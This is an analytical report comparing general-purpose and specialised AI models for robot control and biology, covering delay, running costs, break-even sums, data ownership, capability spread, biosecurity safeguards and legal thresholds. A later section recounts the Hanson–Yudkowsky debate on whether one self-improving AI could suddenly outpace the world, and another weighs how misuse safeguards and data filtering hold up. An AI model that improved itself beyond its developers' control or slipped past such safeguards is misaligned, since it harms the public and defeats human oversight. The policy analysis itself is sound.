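The delay was worst in Galbot's walking test, in which Astra planned the whole-body movements of a simulated humanoid and a separate controller carried them out. According to *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, a 30-second run took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The calls took about 2.8 hours in total, about 330 times as long as the motion they produced. The simulator was paused during every call. PASSAGE, a specialised planner, takes about 0.08 seconds per plan and got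 the same robot to its goal in 13.18 seconds. With Astra's plans, the robot was still 6.5 metres away when the 30-second run ended.

The controllers in Galbot's tests take a new command 20 to 50 times a second. At 50 a second, a controller would need about 2,000 commands in the time Astra takes to answer one call.

Robot arms can tolerate more delay because most objects on a table stay where they are. Li Zhongyu told 易 that a specialised model might finish a task in under 30 seconds when a general-purpose model needs five minutes or more. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra took 7.82 minutes per attempt on one simulated benchmark and 28.43 minutes on RoboDojo, about nine to ten times as long as a family of specialised policies, although the settings were not directly comparable. Li expects better on-board computers and engineering to narrow the gap.

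Delay causes the most trouble when the surroundings keep changing. The SenseTime team built a simulated kitchen whose clock keeps running while the model computes. In one run, Astra correctly decided to turn off a burner once an egg had set, but turned it off about 90 seconds late, and the egg charred. Long runs also wear out real machines. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that an overheated torso ended both of one robot's attempts to collect flowers.

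A factory could make up for slow robots by buying more of them, as long as the parts stay still. 虎嗅网 reports a 37-second cycle time for loading parts on a BMW line. Nvidia's Astranomy study measured an average of 18.56 seconds per Astra decision, which leaves time for about two decisions per part. If a job takes 2.5 minutes and a part arrives every 37 seconds, five arms working in turn can keep up. A five-minute job would need nine. Extra arms require money and floor space, and they would not help a robot catch a slipping plate.

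A robot that depends on a remote model also needs a fallback for when the connection fails. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a household-robot competition in which Astra controls the simulated robot on 14 tasks that the team's own learned policy does badly. If Astra's service returns an error, or three answers in a row arrive too late, the learned policy finishes the attempt. A typical Astra attempt still took 0.63 hours, about 17 times real time, and cost tens of dollars.

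### What an attempt costs

Reported prices for one attempt range from $0.94 to $55, mostly because the tasks and harnesses differ. The lowest is Robocurve's estimate for Astra putting a block into a bowl with a real robot arm, which took about 2.5 minutes. Robocurve estimated $2.12 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same task. *GPT-6 Astra robots* (Blanco, 2026) attributes the $0.94 figure to "OpenAI Robocurve", but Robocurve is a separate public benefit corporation that tests robots and AI models, according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*.

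Wang and colleagues calculated the $12.53 figure for their JustRUA harness on the simulated RoboDojo tasks. It is a lower bound because they assumed OpenAI would charge its reduced price for every token the model had already processed in the attempt. The $55 figure is for putting one pen into a pen holder, which took more than four hours. 虎嗅网 attributes the figure to the SenseTime team's joint report.

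Galbot published token counts but no price. *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what OpenAI charged per million Astra tokens in September: $10 for new input, $1 for repeated input and $50 for output. At those rates, Galbot's 50 RoboDojo attempts with Astra alone would have cost about $1,440, and the 50 with π0.5's help about $830. The last column of the table divides the cost per attempt by the success rate.

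| Test | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Block into a bowl, real arm (Robocurve) | $0.94 | $0.99 |
| Puzzle piece into its slot, real arm (Robocurve) | $1.36 | $13.60 |
| RoboDojo with the JustRUA harness | At least $12.53 | About $29 |
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra with π0.5 (Galbot) | $16.60 | $35 |
| Ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra alone (Galbot) | $28.80 | $111 |

Attempts at harder tasks cost more and fail more often, so the cost per success rises faster than the cost per attempt. This raises Astra's cost per success most for delicate work, where specialised policies are strongest.

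Much of the cost comes from reprocessing the same material. At each decision, the harness sends the model the whole history of the attempt, including every earlier image. If each of 60 decisions adds 4,000 tokens, the model processes 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 60), or about 7.3 million tokens. Doubling the number of decisions would roughly quadruple that total.

A harness can leave out the history, as Nvidia did in one version of Astranomy. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) reports that this version cost $1.96 per task and succeeded 66.3% of the time. A version that kept its history and checked its own results succeeded 74.8% of the time, at $36.40 per success. The cheaper version used about 190 times fewer tokens but cost only about 19 times less, probably because it benefited little from the discount on repeated input. Token counts alone are therefore a poor guide to a robot's running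 cost.

### When a specialised model pays for itself

The simplest break-even rule compares the building cost, F, with the number of uses times the saving per use, N × s. Any gain in accuracy has a value too, A, which makes the full rule:

F < N × s + A

If a specialised model is used N times and avoids a failure that the general-purpose model would have made in a fraction d of those uses, it saves A = N × d × c, where c is the cost of each failure. If the specialised model is less accurate than the general-purpose one, A is negative.

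Suppose a factory cell handles one part every 37 seconds for 16 hours a day, or about 1,560 parts a day. The general-purpose model costs $0.94 per part, as in Robocurve's bowl test. The other numbers are assumptions. The specialised model costs $200,000 to build and $0.02 per part to run. It succeeds 99% of the time, against 95% for the general-purpose model, and each failure costs $2. The specialised model therefore saves $0.92 per part in running costs and another 0.04 × $2 = $0.08 through fewer failures. At $1.00 saved per part, it recovers its build cost after 200,000 parts, or about 128 days.

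The table shows how the answer moves as the assumptions change, with each row adding a change to the row above.

| Assumption | Benefit per part | Parts to break even | Time for one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $1.00 | 200,000 | 4 months |
| General-purpose price falls to a tenth | $0.154 | 1.3 million | 2.3 years |
| Accuracy becomes equal | $0.074 | 2.7 million | 4.8 years |
| Building cost falls to $5,000 | $0.074 | 68,000 | 6 weeks |

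Accuracy can also reverse the answer. If the price fell to a tenth and the general-purpose model became four percentage points more accurate than the specialised one, each use of the specialised model would lose money, so no number of parts would repay the cost of building it.

The answer also depends on whether the uses are counted for one household or across all of a company's robots. A household that gives its robot 20 tasks a day would need 27 years to reach 200,000 uses. A company with 10,000 such robots would reach that number in a day, provided that one model could serve all the homes.

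In biology, users often pay nothing for the specialised model itself, because laboratories can download ESM2 for free, so the choice depends on running costs. If a general-purpose model wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each mutation, it would cost $0.10 per mutation at Astra's price. Judging all 5,700 single swaps in a protein of 300 amino acids one at a time would cost $570, while ESM2 could score them for a few cents of computing. A chemist choosing among ten candidates would pay $1 to use the general-purpose model, and its better explanation could easily be worth that. Delay matters far less than it does for a robot, since the laboratory test that follows may take weeks.

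### Falling prices and smaller models

There are already ways to make general-purpose models cheaper to use. Popular AI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol costs 2.5 times less per token than Astra, though GPT-5.5, from the same generation of models, could hardly control a robot. Better harnesses can save a similar amount. When the SenseTime team let Astra choose how many movements to make before its next decision, token use fell by 55% and the success rate rose slightly.

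So far, though, developers have often spent more to get better results. The changes that made JustRUA much more successful also raised its cost per attempt from $3.76 to $12.53. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) projects that, by late 2027, the best system could complete 90% of the most difficult tasks on one major test of physical robots. Each task would take minutes and cost roughly $12. The projection assumes that progress will continue at the pace of the three months since September, a short record to extrapolate from. Even at that price, a home robot that did ten such tasks a day would cost about $44,000 a year.

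The cost of building specialised models is falling too, partly because general-purpose models can now build them. In *The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026), Astra built models for interpreting images of the Earth from above. Each run cost between $40 and $191 in model fees and took at most 12 hours. In robotics, 凤凰网科技 reports that Nvidia adapted its GR00T 2 model to new tasks with five demonstrations each and about half an hour of training on a single graphics card, raising its average success rate from 40% to 95%. These figures exclude staff time, safety tests and, for GR00T 2, the far larger cost of the original model. They still make it plausible that building a model costs a few thousand dollars per task, as in the last row of the table.

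Distillation can give a robot much of a large model's skill without its delay. For a robot task, it could work like this:

1. Astra does the task many times, slowly, while software records the camera images and the movements.
2. The developers discard the failures and cut out the pauses between movements.
3. They train a small policy on the remaining recordings and install it on the robot.
4. When the small policy gets stuck, Astra takes over, and its corrections go into the next round of training.

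At Robocurve's prices, 100 successful recordings would cost about $100 for the bowl task and $1,360 for the puzzle. The small policy would also make Astra affordable as a backup. If the policy cost $0.02 per attempt and used Astra in one attempt out of 50, the average cost would be about $0.04 per attempt. Ding Zhezhang, the data-company founder, told 易 that new companies could take on the work of connecting a large model to a fast one on the robot.

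A small policy can learn from Astra only what Astra can do. Astra moves in short steps with long waits between them, so its recordings would be poor training data for pouring smoothly or catching something that slips. Robots can learn some of these skills by practising instead. Nvidia used trial and error on real robots to train policies that plug in cables and chargers, and 凤凰网科技 reports success rates of 94% and 96%. Contracts may be another obstacle, because OpenAI's terms of use have barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. OpenAI faces no such restriction, which adds to the cost advantage it already has in distilling its own model.

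### Who holds the data

Apart from shared collections such as Open X-Embodiment, most robot recordings belong to the companies that made them, but a well-funded newcomer can catch up quickly in hours of recording. At OpenAI's laboratory in San Francisco, people use 3D-printed hand controllers to guide robot arms through jobs such as folding clothes and putting bread in a toaster. Assuming each of its roughly 100 workers recorded five usable hours a day, the laboratory would match the 10,000 hours behind Physical Intelligence's π0 in 20 working days. It would take five working days to match the total for a recent model from the robot maker Unitree, which used about 2,500 hours, according to 凤凰网科技.

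Varied training data is harder to buy than a large quantity of it. Tests of π0.5 found that recordings from many robots and many homes mattered most, but OpenAI's laboratory relied mainly on robot arms in one building. OpenAI has planned a second site in Richmond, California, but it broke up its robotics team in November and has not said whether the laboratory's work will change.

A large fleet of working robots would produce far more data than any laboratory. If the 10,000 robots that Chen Tianxing imagines each worked 16 hours a day, they would record 160,000 hours daily, about 320 times the laboratory's assumed output. Most of the recordings would show the same few movements, and labelling them all would be expensive. 虎嗅网 cites an Nvidia estimate that labelling an hour of robot video with Astra at its highest reasoning setting costs $88.50. At that rate, labelling one day of the fleet's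 recordings would cost about $14 million. The owner would do better to keep only the failures and surprises. These are also the hardest events to stage in a laboratory, so a fleet's data should protect its owner from competitors best in work where mistakes are rare and costly.

For ordinary tasks, the protection a company gets from owning demonstrations is likely to fade as models need fewer of them. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) gave Astra one annotated demonstration of each task and compared it with eight policies trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the same tasks, and Astra came third. A rival could record one demonstration, or the five that GR00T 2 used, in a morning. But the SenseTime team found that the demonstrations helped Astra much less on tasks unlike the ones shown, so a company still needs access to the place where the work happens.

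A model can acquire some knowledge about a particular robot without recordings. Astra failed in all three attempts to grasp a toy with one pair of robot hands, then succeeded in all three after a person wrote instructions for the basic grips. For another robot, it wrote its own guide from the manufacturer's documents and some checks of the sensors and controllers. An employee who moves to a competitor could take such knowledge along.

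Companies with general-purpose models are also getting into factories. In November, Google DeepMind showed Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 sorting metal brackets in Mercedes-Benz plants in Germany and Hungary. One Google model followed the production order, and another, trained on robot movements, controlled the arms and hands. Data from one plant gives a robotics start-up less of an advantage if Google can get similar data by signing a contract with another plant.

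Li thinks value in robotics will move towards varied, high-quality data and products that keep generating it. He expects companies that make only a robot model to struggle. A company with a robot fleet could survive that shift by training on its own recordings or licensing them to OpenAI, but a company with a model and no deployed robots has nothing comparable to sell.

Private laboratory data probably protects its owners for longer than robot data does. Protein sequences are public, but drug companies keep private most measurements of their own molecules, including the many molecules that failed. A competitor can film another company's robot loading a machine, but it can get those measurements only by making the molecules and repeating the experiments. Owners do share access on their own terms. In 2025, Eli Lilly launched TuneLab, a service that offers smaller companies models trained on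 Lilly's research data in return for training data.

Owning the measurements protects the drug company, but not necessarily any specialised model. Its scientists can use them to fine-tune a protein language model, train a small network from scratch, or give a general-purpose model examples in its prompt. They can also switch when a better model comes out, because the company keeps the measurements.

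## How the answer changes the spread of AI capabilities

The three views also lead to different forecasts of when new abilities will appear, who will have them and who will be able to prevent their misuse.

| | Takeover | Persistence | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | One release can bring sudden ability in several fields | Each field advances with its own data | Planning and design jump with each release, and fast or precise work improves more slowly |
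| Who holds the ability | The few companies with the best general-purpose models | Many firms and laboratories with small models | A few companies own the models that direct and build, and many own the small ones |
| Safeguards | The company can refuse requests and vet customers | Anyone with a copy can use it unobserved | Controls cover the general-purpose model but not the small ones |
| Law | Rules for the largest models apply | Most specialised models fall outside those rules | The rules apply to only part of the system |

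### Sudden ability and steady progress

The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra is the best test so far of the forecasts about timing. Zhang and colleagues tested both models on RoboDojo with the same harness, and the success rate rose from 0.88% to 22.48%. OpenAI had not listed this skill among Astra's strengths. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, up from 27.6% for the previous version, according to the Chinese robotics column 机器最前线.

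Success rates can make steady progress look sudden, because an attempt counts only if every step works. Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each one right 39% of the time. It will finish 0.9% of its attempts (0.39⁵). If it gets each step right 74% of the time, it will finish 22%. Roughly doubling the reliability of each step would produce a jump as large as Astra's. But RoboDojo's partial-credit score rose just as steeply, so GPT-5.5 was not regularly getting halfway through the tasks. Some of the gain may have come with GPT-5.6 Sol, an intermediate model that Zhang and colleagues did not test.

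Earlier partial results had given reason to expect progress, though probably not its size. In Anthropic's study of July 2026, Zhang and colleagues note that frontier models were completing more of the intermediate steps in simulated kitchen tasks, though they rarely finished a task. Anthropic had also tested whether Claude could operate a robot dog. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do so alone and got stuck on connecting to the robot. By June 2026, Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the teams had completed, according to *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026).

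It is less clear whether Astra gained this ability without anyone targeting robotics. 定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026), a Chinese business report, cites an estimate by the bank Nomura that OpenAI bought about 10 million hours of robot data in the year before Astra's release. That would be about 70% of the US supply, and a thousand times the recordings used to train Physical Intelligence's π0. 定焦One attributes Astra's skill to this data. The purchases alone don't prove it, because OpenAI's robotics team was then planning a separate model built on video generation, and data bought in the last few months before the release may have come too late for Astra. Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's testers instead see robot control as a by-product of general ability, requiring no special training.

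Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, has looked for signs that language models are specially trained for robotics. Across 21 language models, it found that coding skill predicts robot skill well, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Playground calculated the trend from 13 models, including September's Astra. November's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above the trend, so its odds of outscoring a rival were about nine times what its coding skill would predict. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 190 points above, which made its odds about three times the prediction. Playground believes that the companies now fine-tune their models for robots, but says its public results can't establish the cause.

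Much of the excess seems to have appeared after September. Between the two versions of Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, while the robot rating rose by 317 points. Astra's first success may have come largely from general skills such as coding and spatial reasoning, and the companies may then have begun to train for robots deliberately. If so, the field got a sudden jump that few people had planned, followed by ordinary targeted development.

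Playground's figures also give some support to the persistence view. Specialised robot models have kept improving at roughly the pace of the past two years, doubling their odds against a fixed rival about every five months. Since September, the overall leaders have doubled theirs about every five weeks. In those three months, the leader's odds on precision tasks, the expected strength of specialised models, rose 21-fold after a year without measurable progress. If the general-purpose companies achieved this with purchased robot data, then the pace of progress still depended on data, but the robot companies did not benefit.

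One case shows that a jump like Astra's is possible, but we can't estimate from it how often such jumps happen. People studied robotics closely because the jump happened there, and nobody keeps a list of fields where a new model changed nothing. Better general skills also don't always help much. From Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's models gained 20 percentile points in coding and only 70 points in robot control. In biology, the newest Claude models became much better at spotting changes that disable an enzyme, but they had probably trained on protein sequences, so their developer may have targeted that field.

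Even within robotics, one model can gain different abilities at very different times. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and most played a melody on a toy piano in most attempts. But the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

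A sudden gain in software also takes time to reach workplaces, because few robots could use it. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports that about 5 million industrial robots are in use, most of them built for one repetitive job. Humanoid shipments were about 2,500 in 2024 and should reach around 82,000 in 2026. Reliability is another limit, since a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. General-purpose models could therefore replace specialised ones suddenly in the laboratory but gradually in factories and homes.

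### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had an earlier version of this dispute on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, when they debated whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because he believed that intelligence rests on a fairly small number of deep insights, and that a system with them could improve itself and become better at almost everything. He compared this to the step from apes to humans, in which modest changes to the brain eventually gave one species farming, science and spaceflight.

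Hanson expected progress to be spread across many projects. He argued that a capable system needs a huge stock of knowledge and specialised tools, which no team can produce alone. In an ordinary economy, most innovations are small, and firms buy, copy and combine each other's work. AI projects that shared parts would therefore outdo those that worked in isolation.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his view, because a simple general method had beaten systems that relied on accumulated human expertise. Hanson replied that Go is a single, well-defined task, and that a system able to do most human jobs would still need many different tools.

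Astra's performance supports Yudkowsky's view of how far general ability can reach, since a model trained mainly for other work beat dozens of robot policies. Astra also supports Hanson's view of where ability comes from. General-purpose models learn from the writing of millions of people, and if OpenAI did train Astra on purchased recordings, it relied on the kind of trade he described. Also, no single project pulled far ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in Playground's index in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra took it back eight days later.

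The comparison is limited because the 2008 debate was mainly about an AI that improves itself. Astra's developers trained it, and its skill with robots arrived in an ordinary product release. The case can help settle whether one model can be good at many things, but it provides little evidence about whether such a model would then speed up its own development until no one else could catch up.

### Who holds the ability

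The ability to control robots directly is concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic made the top three models on Artificial Analysis' humanoid test. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a score of 71.0, Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 57.5, and OpenAI's other entry, GPT-6.2 Sol, was third with 53.7. But neither company has a secret that the others lack, since Google's model had similar strengths and weaknesses when Huang and colleagues tested it.

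Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did not fully share this ability in autumn 2026. DeepSeek-Flash, from a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights, almost always failed on RoboDojo. Playground finds that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, is about as good with robots as its coding skill predicts, without the extra gain seen in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

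OpenAI may not control access to this ability for long. If the link between coding and robot control continues, an open-weight model that codes as well as September's Astra should control robots about as well. Companies could then run it on their own computers without paying OpenAI or asking its permission. General-purpose models would still remove the need for separate robot models, but the ability to control robots would spread much more widely than it has so far.

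Specialised robot models already come from many kinds of company. The ten best entries in Zhang and colleagues' ranking include models from the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. If specialised models last, firms like these will still be able to control robots with their own models. But power could still be concentrated, because a company that really did buy 70% of a country's robot data could make it hard for smaller firms to train competitive models of any kind.

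Dividing the work between general models and specialised programs can leave fewer developers creating new abilities while letting more people use them. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes programs that Claude Opus 5.5 helped develop for a two-armed robot. In physical trials across eight tasks, the robot ran the programs without the model and succeeded 92.1% of the time. A factory could keep using such a program after cancelling its subscription to the model, or copy it to a thousand robots.

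General-purpose models can spread biological capabilities in the same way. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5, it said the model had worked largely autonomously for more than a week, assembling data on millions of cells from 138 animal species. The model then designed and trained a small network to find cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. Anthropic reports that this network outperformed a recent model published in *Science* that was 100 times larger. Almost any laboratory could run a network of that size, even though few companies could have made Mythos 5.

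### How investors and robot companies reacted

Investors quickly began to distinguish companies that make robot models from those that make robots. Many had valued robot-model companies assuming that robotics would develop separately from language models and produce its own equivalent of OpenAI. An investor told 定焦One that companies making only robot models would now lose value, and that those with fewer than 1,000 AI chips would struggle to survive against companies making general-purpose models.

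Shares in the robot maker Unitree rose more than 70% in the last two weeks of October, and 定焦One attributes much of the rise to Astra. Investors seem to have bet that models would become interchangeable and that cheap, reliable hardware would become more valuable.

虎嗅网 reports that investment in Chinese robotics fell in September, but Astra was not the only reason. Investors had already become more cautious because regulators were examining humanoid companies' stock-market listings more strictly and sales had not kept up with valuations. The funding figures therefore can't show how much investors feared takeover by general-purpose models. The clearest sign of that fear is that some investors have started to ask whether such a model could replace the company they are considering.

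Suppliers of robot data did well after Astra. The founder of a data company told 定焦One that before Astra, the market price of video from wearable cameras had sometimes fallen from 300 yuan an hour to a few tens of yuan. After Astra, the company received more orders in two weeks than in the previous two months. Some came from general-purpose AI companies that had previously only asked for prices, which suggests that these companies do not expect text and images alone to be enough.

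Companies that build general-purpose models are also investing in the specialised approach. 定焦One reports that DeepSeek has agreed to lead a funding round worth tens of millions of dollars for Winverse AI, a start-up that makes robot models. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has advertised dozens of robotics jobs in its AI model team. These companies may want specialised models, or they may mainly want people who know how to collect and use robot data.

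Robot-model companies disagree about how to respond. Wang Hao, of X Square Robot, told 易 that some have joined a "surrender" camp, which has stopped developing models and plans only to deploy other companies'. Shen Yujun, chief scientist of the robotics company Ant Lingbo, compared the shock to what firms that adapted language models faced two or three years ago, when better base models made much of their work pointless. According to 虎嗅网, Jia Peng, another robotics founder, told the same Shanghai conference that Astra was not yet productive enough to matter commercially and might need another three to five years to get there.

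Researchers were divided too. According to the investor Chen Zhe, someone asked more than 100 of them about Astra at the IROS conference in Pittsburgh. About a third thought that robotics research was over, while the largest group saw large models as useful tools. The most common answer was thus closer to a division of labour than to a takeover, although the poll was informal and people at a conference do not represent the whole field. In November, Jim Fan of Nvidia opened a talk to roboticists by warning that "winter is coming" and closed it with "summer is coming".

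### Safeguards against biological misuse

In biology, the choice between a few large models and many small ones also affects how easily someone could misuse them. The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two risks in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* (2023). Language models could help people with little training by explaining things and solving problems. Biological design tools, such as specialised protein models, could help skilled people make something more dangerous than they otherwise could. A general-purpose model that absorbed the design tools would combine the two risks.

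Such a model would also be easier to control, as long as its weights stayed with the company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security research can apply for access to Mythos. If the company discovers a weakness in its safeguards, it can fix the problem for all users at once, and it can close the accounts of users who behave suspiciously.

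These controls depend on the company's uncertain judgement of the risk. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 can't substitute for human expertise in developing biological weapons. But the company finds it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use it for that purpose. Strict safeguards can also block ordinary biology questions, and a scientist outside a large institution may find it harder to get approval.

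Once a small model's weights are public, its developer can't recall the copies, see what people do with them or add safeguards to them. The research group Epoch AI surveyed more than 360 biology models in early 2025 and found that only about 3% had any safeguards. Most of these models pose little danger by themselves, and open access has helped laboratories that couldn't afford to train their own. If specialised models persisted, laboratories would keep that benefit, but developers would still have no control over the copies.

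Under a division of labour, a company can supervise its general-purpose model but not necessarily the specialised models it builds. For example, Anthropic could monitor Mythos 5 while it built the cell network, but the finished network does not inherit Mythos 5's safeguards, and its owner can share it. A company that wants to limit the spread of such models has to decide which ones its own model may build, before anybody downloads them.

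Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on such viruses. The small open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without data on viruses and certain toxins. Unlike account checks, this protection remains in place when someone copies the weights, but it also makes the models less useful for vaccine research.

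In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the approach by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of language models with nearly 7 billion parameters. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did about as well on unrelated tasks. The protection withstood deliberate tampering much better than safeguards added after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information given to it, so the researchers recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

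Data exclusion was much less effective against hacking. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to only 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%. That is probably because hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to have.

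This result suggests that data exclusion will be less effective if general-purpose models absorb specialised ones. If a model can assemble a skill from general abilities, as Chen Tianxing argues for robot control, leaving out the field's data will not reliably prevent it from acquiring that skill. Exclusion should work best where models need the field's own data, as they seem to for the detailed effects of protein sequences. It may therefore be a better safeguard for specialised biology models than for future general-purpose ones. One hacking test and a few biology models are too little evidence to say how large the difference is.

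Some safeguards work the same way whether or not general-purpose models absorb specialised ones. Many companies that make DNA to order check customers and compare requested sequences with those of known dangerous organisms. These checks apply whether a person, a protein model or Claude produced the sequence. They would matter more if specialised models persisted, because no company would control users' access to the model.

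### Which models the law covers

Laws on advanced AI mostly define which models they cover by how general the model is, how much computation was used to train it and how large its developer is. Specialised biology models usually meet none of these criteria.

| Rule | Generality | Training computation (operations) | Developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Must perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Above 10²³ as a guide, with extra duties above 10²⁵ | No threshold |
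| California SB 53 | Broad training data, general output and many possible tasks | Above 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million a year |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follows California's approach | Above 10²⁶ | Main duties above $500 million a year |
| US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | None for reporting | Above 10²⁶, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | No threshold |

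For example, training the largest version of Evo 2 used about one forty-fifth of the computation needed to reach the threshold in California and New York. This version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token. Counting each letter as a token, that gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

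The same figure is well above the EU's indicative threshold of 10²³, but the European Commission's guidelines also require a model to be general. A model that only plays chess or models the weather, for example, does not count as general-purpose even if it exceeds the threshold. A model that takes in and produces only DNA would very probably be excluded for the same reason. It would then also escape the extra EU duties for models with "systemic risk", which apply only to general-purpose models.

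The US order issued under President Biden set a reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was one thousandth of the general one. Training Evo 2 took about 22 times that much computation, so its developers would have had to report on it if the order had still been in force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the three laws in the table has a comparable threshold for biology.

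If general-purpose models took over, more biological ability would fall under these laws, because it would be in leading models that are general, use enormous amounts of computation and come from rich companies. California's law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with making biological weapons. But these laws focus on the most severe dangers. They do not require a company to test whether a new model can control a robot before releasing it, so another surprise like Astra's would be legal.

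The laws are harder to apply if general-purpose and specialised models divide the work. A university that adapts a general-purpose model for biology usually does not take on the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does so only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. A small network that a general-purpose model builds from scratch would probably be too narrow for any of these laws to cover, even if they all cover the model that built it. Distilled models cause a similar problem, because training them takes far less computation.

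The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, covers a finished robot and its safety functions, whichever model controls it. A robot maker therefore can't avoid responsibility for a dangerous arm by using a small model. No equivalent product law covers a protein model that somebody downloads and uses on a laptop.

Legislators could restore a lower threshold for biology, but it would still miss the smallest models, which are the easiest to copy. They could also regulate models by ability instead of size. Those rules would apply equally to a small specialised model and to Claude, but someone would have to test hundreds of biology models, many of them from university groups with no legal staff. Regulators would also have to keep some of the test results secret, since a public list of the most dangerous models would help people who want to misuse them.
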